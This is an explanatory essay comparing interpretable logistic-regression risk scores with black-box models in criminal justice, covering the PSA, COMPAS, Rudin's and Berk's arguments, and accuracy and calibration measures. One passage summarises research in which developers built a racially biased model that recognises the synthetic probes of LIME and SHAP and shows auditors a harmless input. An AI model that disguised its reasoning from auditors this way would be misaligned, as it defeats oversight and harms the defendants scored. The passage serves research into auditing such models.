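# Interpretable logistic regression or more accurate black boxes for criminal justice risk scores

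## How a criminal justice risk score is built and judged

A criminal justice risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to commit a new offence, face a new arrest or miss a court date within a set period. Courts, prisons, parole boards and probation services in many countries use these scores. To build one, analysts take the records of people who passed through the system earlier, find which recorded facts were associated with these outcomes, and write a rule that turns those facts into a score for each new person. The rules range from ones short enough to work through with a pencil to computer models with thousands of branches, too large for anyone to work through.

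Statisticians, lawyers and computer scientists disagree over which kind of model is fit for decisions about liberty. Some want an interpretable model, one whose full computation a person can follow from the inputs to the score. The usual example is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the sum into a probability. Others would accept a more complex model if it predicted better, since a wrong forecast can keep a harmless person in jail or release a dangerous one. Both positions depend on how the scores work and how well they predict, so weighing them takes some arithmetic.

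Researchers cannot directly observe reoffending (recidivism), so they count rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison. These counts leave out unreported crimes.

### Which decisions use the scores, and who makes them

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many American judges receive a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. Four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) use it statewide, and staff complete hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a computer calculates the score when the jail books a defendant, and the judge has the report within 24 hours of the arrest. Local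 officials draw up a table that matches scores to conditions of release, because the score does not itself recommend release or detention. The judge is free to depart from the table.

Parole boards use risk scores to decide whom to release early. Probation services use them to decide how closely to supervise someone and which programmes to offer. Some judges also see them at sentencing, but *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes that role as minor, because American criminal justice punishes people for past crimes and not for predicted ones. The paper says the scores are used most in bail, parole and social services.

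In England and Wales, prison and probation staff complete an assessment called OASys, which contains several scores. The campaign group Statewatch gave the volume in the headline *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, though calling OASys "AI" is a stretch. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, classes OASys as a structured actuarial assessment and contrasts it with AI. The Ministry of Justice planned to replace OASys during 2026 with a new system that also draws on actuarial reoffending data. OASys scores feed into pre-sentence reports, places on programmes and the allocation of cases. They are never the sole basis of a decision about an offender, according to *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues,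 2025), a Ministry of Justice study.

A person makes the final decision in all of these settings, and often decides against the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, reports that judges overrode scores at high rates in several studies.

### From Burgess's parole table to fitted weights

The method is about a century old. In 1926 escaping prisoners in Illinois murdered a deputy warden, and police then found letters showing that officials had been selling paroles. The governor appointed a commission of experts. One member, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, wrote the first risk score that a parole board adopted (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*).

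Burgess took the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them on 21 items, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man got one point for each item on which his group had a below-average violation rate. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the resulting table. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points. Because each item counts equally, this is an unweighted sum score. Modern versions usually count risk factors instead of favourable ones.

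Some of the items would be unusable today. Burgess sorted men into social types that included the hobo and the ne'er-do-well, and Stevenson and Cox trace much of this vocabulary to eugenic ideas about inborn criminality. Illinois began using the tool in its prisons in 1933 and for decades was the only state to use one.

Critics objected almost immediately that Burgess gave strong and weak predictors the same single point. In 1954 Bernard Kirby published a parole table with weights fitted by least squares, the method behind ordinary regression, but the gain over arbitrary weights was slight. Fitted weights later became normal practice. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, shows that American tools also used fewer and fewer factors over the century and came to focus on criminal record. The British reconviction scale revised in *OGRS 3* (Francis, Humphreys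 and colleagues, 2009) needs only age, gender and criminal history.

### The regression formula, worked for one defendant

Logistic regression works in odds. If the probability of reoffending is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a 50% risk means odds of 1 and a 75% risk means odds of 3. The formula adds up the weighted facts to get the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = constant + (weight 1 × fact 1) + (weight 2 × fact 2) + …

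A second step turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A computer finds the constant and weights that make the outcomes in the old records most probable. These values stay fixed until somebody refits the model.

Take an invented score with two inputs:

log-odds = −0.4 + 0.20 × prior convictions − 0.05 × (age − 18)

A 28-year-old with four prior convictions has log-odds of −0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, which converts to a probability of about 48%. If a clerk records seven priors by mistake, the log-odds rise to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%. Anyone with the formula and the person's file can redo this calculation.

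The number 0.20 is a coefficient, the weight that the regression gives to one input with the other inputs held fixed. Because the formula's sum is the logarithm of the odds, each extra conviction multiplies the odds by e^0.20, or about 1.22, which is called the odds ratio. Three false convictions multiply the odds by about 1.82. The effect on the probability depends on the person's starting risk, so the same three convictions would raise a 5% risk only to about 9%.

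Many agencies want a score that staff can add by hand, so they convert the coefficients into small whole numbers to make a points score. Dividing both coefficients here by 0.20 gives one point for each prior conviction and minus one point for every four full years of age past 18. The 28-year-old then has 4 − 2 = 2 points, or 5 points with the clerk's mistake. Those totals convert back to 50% and 65%, slightly less precise than the 48% and 62% calculated without rounding.

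The PSA came about in much this way. According to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), its developers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and used about 750,000 of them. They tested hundreds of factors and kept nine. Information from interviews with defendants added no predictive power, so they left it out. For the points they rounded the odds ratios from a logistic regression. (That is a looser translation than rounding the coefficients, since odds ratios multiply where coefficients add.) Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints the points in full. These are the ones for a new arrest:

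| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at current arrest | 2 |
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 1 for once, 2 for twice or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A second table converts the total, from 0 to 13, into a score from 1 to 6. Suppose the 28-year-old's four priors are three misdemeanors and a felony, none violent, and one led to a jail sentence. With no pending charge and no missed court dates, the total is 4 points and the score is 3. In the developers' data, 23% of people with that score had a new arrest. The clerk's three extra convictions, if they too were non-violent, would not change the total, because the PSA counts only whether such convictions exist, not how many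 there are. A pending charge entered by mistake would add 3 points and raise the score to 5, and 48% of people with that score had a new arrest.

### More complex models, and two kinds of black box

In the invented formula, a prior conviction adds 0.20 to the log-odds whether the person is 19 or 60. If old convictions are less predictive for older people, the regression will not capture this unless an analyst adds a term for it. More complex models fit such patterns without an analyst specifying them.

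Most black-box models start from the decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions (under 25? more than three priors?) that ends in a prediction. A random forest builds hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the cases and with a random choice of inputs at each split, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and adds their predictions together. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum before it enters the next layer. It may have thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning like "the effect of one more conviction".

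Critics call a model a black box either because it is too complex to understand or because its owner keeps it secret, even if it is simple. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) apply the term to random forests because it is hard to see how the inputs produce the prediction. COMPAS, a commercial American tool, is the best-known secret model, and outside attempts to reconstruct it point to a fairly simple additive formula. FOTRES, which agencies in Switzerland and Germany use, gives its users a risk category but no probability or details of the algorithm, according to Setchi and colleagues.

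Secrecy and complexity also need different remedies. Publishing the formula ends secrecy completely but does much less about complexity. A defence lawyer who downloads a random forest of 500 trees can run it but still cannot follow how it produces a score. A regression that a vendor keeps secret would be simple enough to follow if it were published, while a secret random forest has both problems.

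### How to tell whether a score predicts well

Suppose a risk score sorts 1,000 people into three bands, a court then releases them all, and 300 reoffend. The figures are invented, but the score performs about as well as a typical real tool.

| Estimated risk | People | Reoffended | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 550 | 90 | 460 |
| 30% to 50% | 250 | 90 | 160 |
| Over 50% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

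To act on the score, somebody has to pick a threshold above which the court treats a person as high risk. At a threshold of 50%, the court flags 200 people, 80 of whom would not have reoffended (false positives), and misses 180 people who did reoffend (false negatives). Lowering the threshold to 30% halves the false negatives to 90 and triples the false positives to 240. Statistics cannot settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative for this reason. Zeng and colleagues complain that, in practice, users pick their thresholds arbitrarily.

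Accuracy, the share of people whom the court classified correctly, is an obvious but poor measure of quality. The 50% threshold classifies 74% of the 1,000 people correctly and the 30% threshold 67%, but a court that flagged nobody would get 70% right. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Setchi and colleagues followed 274,811 people with convictions for nine years, and 4.2% of them went on to commit serious violence. A model that cleared everyone would be 95.8% accurate and would miss all of the roughly 11,500 violent offenders. Criminologists have known about this problem since at least 1949, when Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared 22 published parole tables with a blanket forecast that everyone would do what most parolees did. Schuessler reports that the tables made, on average, only 16% fewer errors than the blanket forecast.

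Most studies therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which needs no threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The three bands above have an AUC of about 0.71.

A risk score can have a decent AUC even if most people who score high don't reoffend. The PSA has a separate six-point scale for violent arrests, and the top three scores put a "violence flag" in the report to the judge. In the developers' data, the rate of new violent arrests was 4.3% at the lowest of those three scores and 11.1% at the highest, so almost nine in ten people in the riskiest group had no such arrest. For very rare outcomes, some analysts prefer a measure that focuses on the people flagged. Setchi and colleagues chose the area under the precision-recall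 curve, which plots the share of flagged people who offend (precision) against the share of offenders who are flagged (recall). For serious violence, a model no better than chance gets 0.042 on this measure, compared with 0.5 on AUC.

The AUC measures how well a score ranks people, not whether its probabilities are right. If a programmer halved every probability in the table, the AUC would stay at 0.71, but a judge would read a 60% risk as 30%. Checking calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates, would reveal the error. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten people with a predicted risk of 10% should reoffend. But a score that gave all 1,000 people a 30% risk would be perfectly calibrated and still useless for distinguishing between them. The Ministry of Justice checks both ranking and calibration when it revalidates the scores for England and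 Wales.

A score's calibration also worsens over time. Illinois updated Burgess's table in 1938, and within two years parolees at every score level were violating less often than the table implied, by about 13 percent on average. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that very few validation studies report calibration. This is a serious gap because the threshold for detention is often defined in terms of probability.

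The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.48 for the 28-year-old has a squared error of 0.27 if he reoffends and 0.23 if he does not. Using the observed rate in each person's band as the forecast produces a Brier score of 0.18 across the 1,000 people, compared with 0.21 for forecasting 30% for everyone. The improvement looks small because most of the uncertainty about individuals remains.

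All of these measures leave out people detained until trial, because nobody knows what they would have done if a judge had released them. The PSA's developers, for example, could use only defendants who spent some time free before trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If judges detain people for reasons the data don't record, a score can perform better or worse among released defendants than it would among everyone who comes before the court.

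### What deployed tools are made of

Courts mostly do not use advanced machine learning, although public debate often assumes they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools in use around the world rest on classical statistics. The PSA's points come from a logistic regression. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised, one of the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation, dates from the 1990s, and its designers based the form of the score on theory and earlier research rather than leaving it to an algorithm. In England and Wales, the main tools for predicting violence are logistic regressions, and analysts there have restricted the criminal-history inputs to counts that staff can do in their heads.

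The review names only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, a random forest at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, but Setchi and colleagues describe two more random forests. One was used for probation cases in Philadelphia from 2009 to 2017, and the other at Durham Constabulary in England from 2016 to 2021. Neither is still in use, so the review's main point holds. Future tools may use a different kind of model. After testing three types, Setchi and colleagues suggested that the ministry consider explainable boosting machines, which fit a separate curve to each input and add up the results, so that staff can inspect every curve.

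Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. The evidence is mostly American, and they do not think it is strong enough to show which tool predicts best or how well any of them would work in a new place. The AUCs are still well above chance but far from perfect. At an AUC of 0.64, the score ranks the wrong person as riskier in about 36 of every 100 pairs, and at 0.73 in about 27.

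## The case for requiring an interpretable model

With AUCs this modest, courts will make many mistakes even if they use the scores as intended. One side of the dispute concludes that judges and defendants must at least be able to see how a score was calculated. The best-known argument for this is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also co-authored the papers by Zeng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Her group develops the kind of interpretable method she recommends, so she has a stake in the outcome.

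### Rudin's argument

Rudin finds that on tables of meaningful facts, such as age and counts of convictions, logistic regression and other simple models usually predict about as well as neural networks and random forests, provided the analysts have prepared the data properly. Neural networks do have a large advantage on images, where the inputs are raw pixels. She rejects the common assumption that a more complex model must predict better. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models get easier to understand, but the chart has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on data.

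Rudin adds that analysts rarely fit a model once and stop. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of records. The team gained much more by reading its models, spotting problems in the data and preparing the data again. A readable model makes this easier and so may end up more accurate. But this is one project about power cables, and it doesn't show what judges can do with a readable model. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that where many different models fit the data almost equally well, one of them is likely to be simple. She accepts that some field might need a black box, but says she has not yet found one.

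Rudin objects to keeping a complex model and adding a post hoc explanation, as defenders of black boxes often propose. Such an explanation is a simplified account of the model's output, produced by a second method. If it agreed with the model completely, it would be the model, and the agency would not need the black box. If it agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong for one defendant in ten, and defendants cannot tell whether the explanation they received is wrong.

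An explanation can also match a black box's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a black box uses age and criminal record but not race. Age and criminal record are both correlated with race in the American data Rudin has worked with, so a second model meant to explain the black box could imitate it fairly well by using race. A defendant would then read that his score was high because he is black, even though the black box did not use race.

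This reasoning applies to explanations that approximate a whole model. An explanation of a single decision can be short and exact even when the model is long, as Rudin's appendix shows. If a bank refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, it only needs to show a refused applicant a condition she met. A random forest's predictions can't be explained this way, because every tree contributes to every prediction.

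Judges often know things that are not in the database, and they can adjust a score for these more easily if they can follow how it was calculated. COMPAS, for instance, does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. If they could see the formula, they would notice that the seriousness of the charge was missing, and the weights on the other factors would give them some idea of how far to adjust.

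They could also check the inputs. COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire variables. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about three-quarters of forms that long will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 9% for the PSA's nine factors. This is an argument for using few inputs, since a random forest with nine inputs would have just as few typing errors. But a readable formula makes it possible to find out whether a particular mistake mattered.

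### Who has to prove what

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on the organisation that wants the black box, and selling one when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. She also proposes a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

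Companies would object that they cannot profit from a formula anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, although she concedes that too broad a mandate could drive firms away from useful work. She also argues that a well-designed score should be hard to game even if it is published, because people would struggle to improve their score without improving what it measures.

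The rule requires an interpretable model only when it performs as well as the black box, so a black box with a real advantage would still be allowed. Someone must also decide what counts as equal performance, such as whether an AUC of 0.70 is equivalent to one of 0.71.

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

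- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. But COMPAS is not a strong opponent. Experts designed it from surveys and theory, and no machine-learning algorithm fitted it to the data, so a tie with COMPAS does not show that three rules can match the best random forest.

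### The right to a glass box

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Rudin make a legal version of the argument in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They propose that courts and legislatures presume in favour of interpretable models throughout criminal justice. They use "glass box" to mean a model that is interpretable, not merely public.

To overcome the presumption, the government would have to show something like a compelling state interest. Garrett and Rudin think national security might occasionally qualify. A new system that performs much better might also qualify, if the government could show why no interpretable model would be adequate. This standard is stricter than Rudin's earlier rule, which only required a black box to predict better.

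They base the right on existing protections for defendants, including access to evidence that helps the defence, cross-examination of prosecution witnesses and an effective lawyer. One of their examples is a program New York City used to analyse DNA mixtures. After a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the source code, experts found serious flaws and the city stopped using the program. The city had simply kept the code secret, so disclosure was enough to expose the flaws.

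These protections are strongest before and during a trial. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that due process requires less at bail hearings and sentencing, where judges see risk scores. They argue that the government has almost no justification for using a black box in those settings, because black boxes do not predict better. Their legal argument therefore depends most on their claim about accuracy when it is applied to risk scores. They also want legislation, partly because courts have enforced these rights unevenly. In 2024 they knew of no American law or bill that required interpretable models.

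### Two attempts to reconstruct COMPAS

COMPAS is a good test of whether explanations mislead, because outsiders have tried to explain it without seeing the formula. In the most famous attempt, *Machine Bias*, ProPublica journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and checked who faced new charges within two years. They found that COMPAS had wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. That finding compares scores with outcomes, so it doesn't depend on how the formula works.

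The journalists then tried to isolate the effect of race on the score by controlling for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending. They found that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score for any future crime and 77% more likely to receive a higher score for violent crime. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, think this regression got COMPAS wrong because it assumed that each extra year of age has the same effect. Northpointe's documentation also describes COMPAS this way, as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from the questionnaire. Rudin and her colleagues tested that description by looking at the lowest score in the data at each age. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can reduce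 a score, so the lowest scores should belong to people with no record who are facing their first arrest. Those scores should decrease in a straight line as age rises.

The raw COMPAS score fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that. A straight line fitted to this curve underestimates the scores of the youngest people. Because black defendants in the data were more often young, a regression that assumes a straight line can attribute the difference to race, which could explain ProPublica's result.

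Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to a boosted-tree model reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends weakly on race, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account. They also say that a score based only on age would have equally unfair error rates by ProPublica's measure.

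Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS also has large gaps. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use. The criminal-history items they did have explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, so the missing items may matter a great deal. One is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, which could easily be a proxy for poverty or race. The method also assumes that, at most ages, the data include people who gave the lowest-risk answers to the unseen questions. Rudin and colleagues say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

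ProPublica showed that COMPAS scores were associated with race after one particular adjustment for age, and Rudin and colleagues showed that the adjustment might have created the association. Neither team could say how COMPAS had scored any individual. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible score, and suspected that staff had entered the wrong data, but had no way to check. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after a mistake on his COMPAS form, and he could not show that the mistake had changed his score.

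All of this is evidence against keeping a model secret. Northpointe could have ended the argument about age by publishing the formula. The dispute is weaker evidence against a complex model that anyone can run.

### Can explanation methods be trusted?

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) studied models of that kind using records of 6,172 Broward County defendants. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for explaining a single prediction. Each makes many altered copies of a person's record, runs them through the black box and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are supposed to show how much each input contributed to the prediction. LIME gives more influence to copies that resemble the original record, while SHAP sets each copy's influence using a rule from game theory.

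The altered copies of a defendant's record that LIME and SHAP use to test a model often look unlike any real person, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built a model that rated every black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. They then modified it to recognise the artificial copies and rate them based on a harmless, made-up input. For defendants whose records were not used to build the model, LIME ranked the harmless input first every time, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. Yet the version built to fool LIME still gave all of these defendants the same rating as the original racist model, and the version built to fool SHAP did so for 91%.

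SHAP ranked race as the most important input more often when the developers used two harmless inputs instead of one, but it still failed to do so for 67% of defendants. The experiment assumes that the developers are deliberately deceptive and that the auditor can only submit records and read the results. Even that auditor could have caught this model with a much simpler check, sorting real defendants' scores by race, because the model flagged every black defendant and nobody else.

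Explanations can also fail when no one intends to deceive. Garrett and Rudin cite research in which common explanation methods regularly disagreed with one another. They also say explanations tend to be wrong on close decisions, which are the cases where a defendant has the most reason to want one.

Researchers can respond by building better methods, but it is doubtful that these can ever be enough. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to foil the attack by Slack and colleagues, and uses their COMPAS results for reference. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. They argue that whether race influences the reasoning is a causal question, which observed data cannot answer without further causal assumptions. They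 also cite evidence that explanations are less accurate for demographic minorities.

Full access to the model is a better reply. An auditor with the code could look for a component that detects artificial records, check whether race is an input and test the model on real files. A defendant could ask for a new score with a mistaken entry corrected. That score would be exact because it would come from the model itself rather than an approximation. Rudin is sceptical of explanations such as "you would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt", because many different changes might have led to a loan and the method has to pick one. That objection is weak when the mistaken entry is already known.

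Access would therefore solve many of the problems that COMPAS and the LIME experiments illustrate, but it wouldn't make a complex model simpler. A defendant who didn't know which entry to question could change them one at a time to see how the score changes, but in a random forest the effect of one entry may depend on several others.

### How a computer fits a points score

Rudin's rule has little effect unless someone can find interpretable models that perform well. The traditional way to build a simple score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, which Rudin says tends to lose accuracy. Rounding the best-fitting weights may not produce the best whole-number weights. Newer methods search directly among scores with small whole-number weights.

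Zeng and colleagues used one called SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model). A SLIM score predicts an arrest when a person's points exceed a threshold. The computer chooses the points and the threshold to minimise

share of people misclassified + C × (number of inputs used) + a tiny penalty on large weights

C is the accuracy the analyst would give up to remove one input. If C is 0.01, an input stays in the score only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The last penalty just breaks ties. For example, giving two inputs two points each can produce the same predictions as giving them one point each, and the penalty makes the computer choose the smaller numbers.

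Zeng and colleagues limited the weights to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and allowed at most eight inputs, a limit based on psychological research on how many things people can keep in mind. Within that limit, they set C so low that SLIM never reduced accuracy to shorten the score. They could also penalize false negatives more heavily than false positives, or the reverse, so the score could reflect an agency's own view of how serious each mistake is.

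With the 48 yes-or-no inputs that Zeng and colleagues had, there are about 10 billion billion ways to pick eight and give each a weight, which is too many for the software to try. It skips whole groups of candidate scores by proving that they cannot beat the best one found so far. This search is much slower than fitting an ordinary regression, but an agency only has to run it when it builds or updates its score.

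SLIM predicts yes or no and gives no probability. Its successor RiskSLIM does give one. It replaces the count of errors with the loss that logistic regression uses:

average of log(1 + e^(−y × s)) + C × (number of inputs used)

In this formula, s is the person's total, including a constant, and y is 1 for people who reoffended and −1 for people who did not. A reoffender with a low total adds much more to the loss than one with a high total. RiskSLIM approximates this curved function with flat pieces, which are easier to optimise, and adds more pieces during the search. According to Rudin, it finds the best or nearly the best score within a few minutes for a moderate number of inputs, however many people are in the data.

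One of its scores predicts arrest within three years of leaving prison:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The risk is 12% for a total of −1, 27% for 0, 50% for 1, 73% for 2, 88% for 3 and 95% for 4. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A 28-year-old with four prior arrests, none of them for a local ordinance, has 1 point and a 50% risk. If a clerk adds three arrests that never happened, he has 2 points and a 73% risk, and anyone with the table can see where the extra point came from.

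Rule lists, like points, are readable. CORELS, which produced the three rules for Broward County, minimises errors plus a penalty for each rule, and it found the best list for those data in under a minute. A falling rule list orders its rules from highest risk to lowest, so the riskiest people need the shortest explanation. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to decision trees. Along any path through a falling tree, groups that split off earlier must have a higher risk than groups that split off later.

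The falling-tree algorithm minimises the share of people misclassified plus a penalty for each question where both answers lead to further questions. The larger the penalty, the closer the tree stays to a simple list. In tests on public datasets, falling trees matched or beat falling rule lists and other interpretable models, often with fewer questions for high-risk cases. The main worked example predicts deaths in intensive care rather than arrests.

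The algorithm also returns every falling tree that comes within a chosen margin of the best one, whereas older methods for falling rule lists returned a single model. If a court objected to one of the inputs, it could search the set for a tree that doesn't use that input and predicts nearly as well.

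## The case for using the most accurate model

A court that uses the less accurate of two risk scores will make mistakes that the other score would have avoided. Suppose a jail has room for 200 of 1,000 defendants. Each time a more accurate score leads the court to detain a future reoffender instead of someone who would not reoffend, the court avoids two errors, a detention that prevents no crime and a release that leads to one. Supporters of complex models argue that anyone who gives up this accuracy for a readable formula owes the people affected a justification, which would shift the burden of proof to simple models from black boxes, where Rudin places it.

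The best-known advocate is Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania who builds random forests for criminal justice agencies. Like Rudin, he has a stake in the outcome. But in *Black Box Justice* (Popp, 2017), a magazine profile, he warns that gaining accuracy means giving up some fairness, and that citizens have to choose between them.

### Forecasting without explaining

Berk and Justin Bleich made the statistical case in *Statistical Procedures for Forecasting Criminal Behavior* (2013), which distinguishes explaining crime from forecasting it. A criminologist who wants to explain crime needs a model with interpretable parts, such as a coefficient that estimates the effect of having a job on reoffending, but a parole board gains nothing from coefficients if all it needs is an accurate forecast.

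Several studies had found that machine learning predicted crime no better than logistic regression, although it did much better in other fields. Berk and Bleich attribute the difference to the shape of the decision boundary, the line that divides the people a model classes as future reoffenders from everyone else. In the invented formula from the first section, the boundary at a 50% threshold runs through two prior convictions at age 18, four and a half at 28 and seven at 38. This is a straight line, the only kind of boundary that a regression on age and convictions can produce without extra terms. A random forest's boundary can have steps, curves and isolated regions. The two methods will therefore perform about equally well if the true boundary is nearly straight, but the forest will be more accurate, sometimes by a lot, if it is complicated.

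Suppose, as an extreme case, that the reoffending rate is 60% for young people with short records and older people with long records, and 30% for young people with long records and older people with short ones. If the four groups are the same size, a regression on age and record gives everybody a 45% risk. At a 50% threshold, it flags nobody and is right 55% of the time. A small decision tree separates the groups and is right 65% of the time.

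Nobody knows beforehand how complicated the decision boundary is, so Berk and Bleich think choosing a regression is a gamble that the boundary is simple, with serious consequences if it isn't. They see no reason to keep using logistic regression for forecasts.

The point about boundaries is correct, but an agency can fit both models and compare them on cases not used to fit either one, as Rudin's weaker rule would require. In the four-group example, an analyst who noticed the pattern could also fix the regression by adding a term that multiplies age by record. The forest's advantage is therefore limited to patterns nobody noticed, and how many of those exist in criminal records is an empirical question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence from simulations mixed, and suggest that a handful of facts about age and criminal history may not contain many such patterns.

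Berk and Bleich also value random forests because an agency can build in its view of how bad each kind of error is. Most agencies think it is worse to release a violent person than to detain a harmless one. If officials decide that the first error is five times as bad, the analyst can weight it five times as heavily when growing the trees.

A regression can reflect the same judgement through its threshold. Flagging a person with reoffending probability p makes sense when the expected cost of a release is larger than the expected cost of a detention:

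p × (cost of a false negative) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive)

If an agency considers a false negative five times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for classifying someone as high risk is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. If it considers them equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Setting the threshold this way works as long as the predicted probabilities are well calibrated. Weighting the errors during training still has some advantage if the regression has the wrong shape, because the model can then be fitted most closely around the agency's threshold. But analysts can weight the errors in a regression too, and Zeng and colleagues did so with their points scores.

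### Pennsylvania's parole forecasts

Pennsylvania's parole board has used random forest forecasts developed by Berk's team in real decisions. In 2008 two men on parole in the state shot and killed two police officers, and the governor ordered a review of the parole system. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, then paid for new forecasting tools. Berk's team tested several machine-learning methods on the state's prison data and found that random forests worked best. The board phased in the forecasts during the second half of 2012 and used them regularly from 2013.

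For each prisoner, board members saw a forecast of an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. They also saw whether the forecast's reliability was low, medium or high, based on how much the trees in the forest agreed.

In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) studied how forecasts affected decisions about prisoners up for parole for the first time. During the phase-in, some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing. Which ones were late was almost random, except that staff gave priority to prisoners whose current sentence was for violence. The board released 62% of prisoners when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. Berk thinks the difference is too small to matter, since changes in the board's membership or in the mix of prisoners could have produced it. The clearest sign of an effect was among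 prisoners without a current violent offence. When the random forest predicted violence with high reliability, the board released 39% of them if it saw the forecast and 54% if it did not. The same forecast made no difference for prisoners with a current violent offence.

Berk also argues that the board may have started releasing different people. He fitted a second random forest to decisions the board made with forecasts, then applied it to the prisoners whose forecasts had arrived late. The model projected that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17% of those it had released and released 48% of those it had refused, reversing about 29% of all decisions. But Berk's models of the board's decisions were wrong about 30% of the time, so nearly all of these reversals could be model errors. Berk warns against taking the figures literally.

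The result for rearrests is more favourable. Berk followed 10,381 people for two years after their release between 2011 and 2013 and used regression discontinuity to look for a sudden change around the date when most hearings began to have forecasts. The odds of an arrest for a non-violent crime while under supervision fell by 19%, and the odds for a violent crime fell by 34%. Based on Berk's odds for the period just before the change, this works out as a fall from about 35% to 30% for any arrest and from 3.3% to 2.3% for a violent one.

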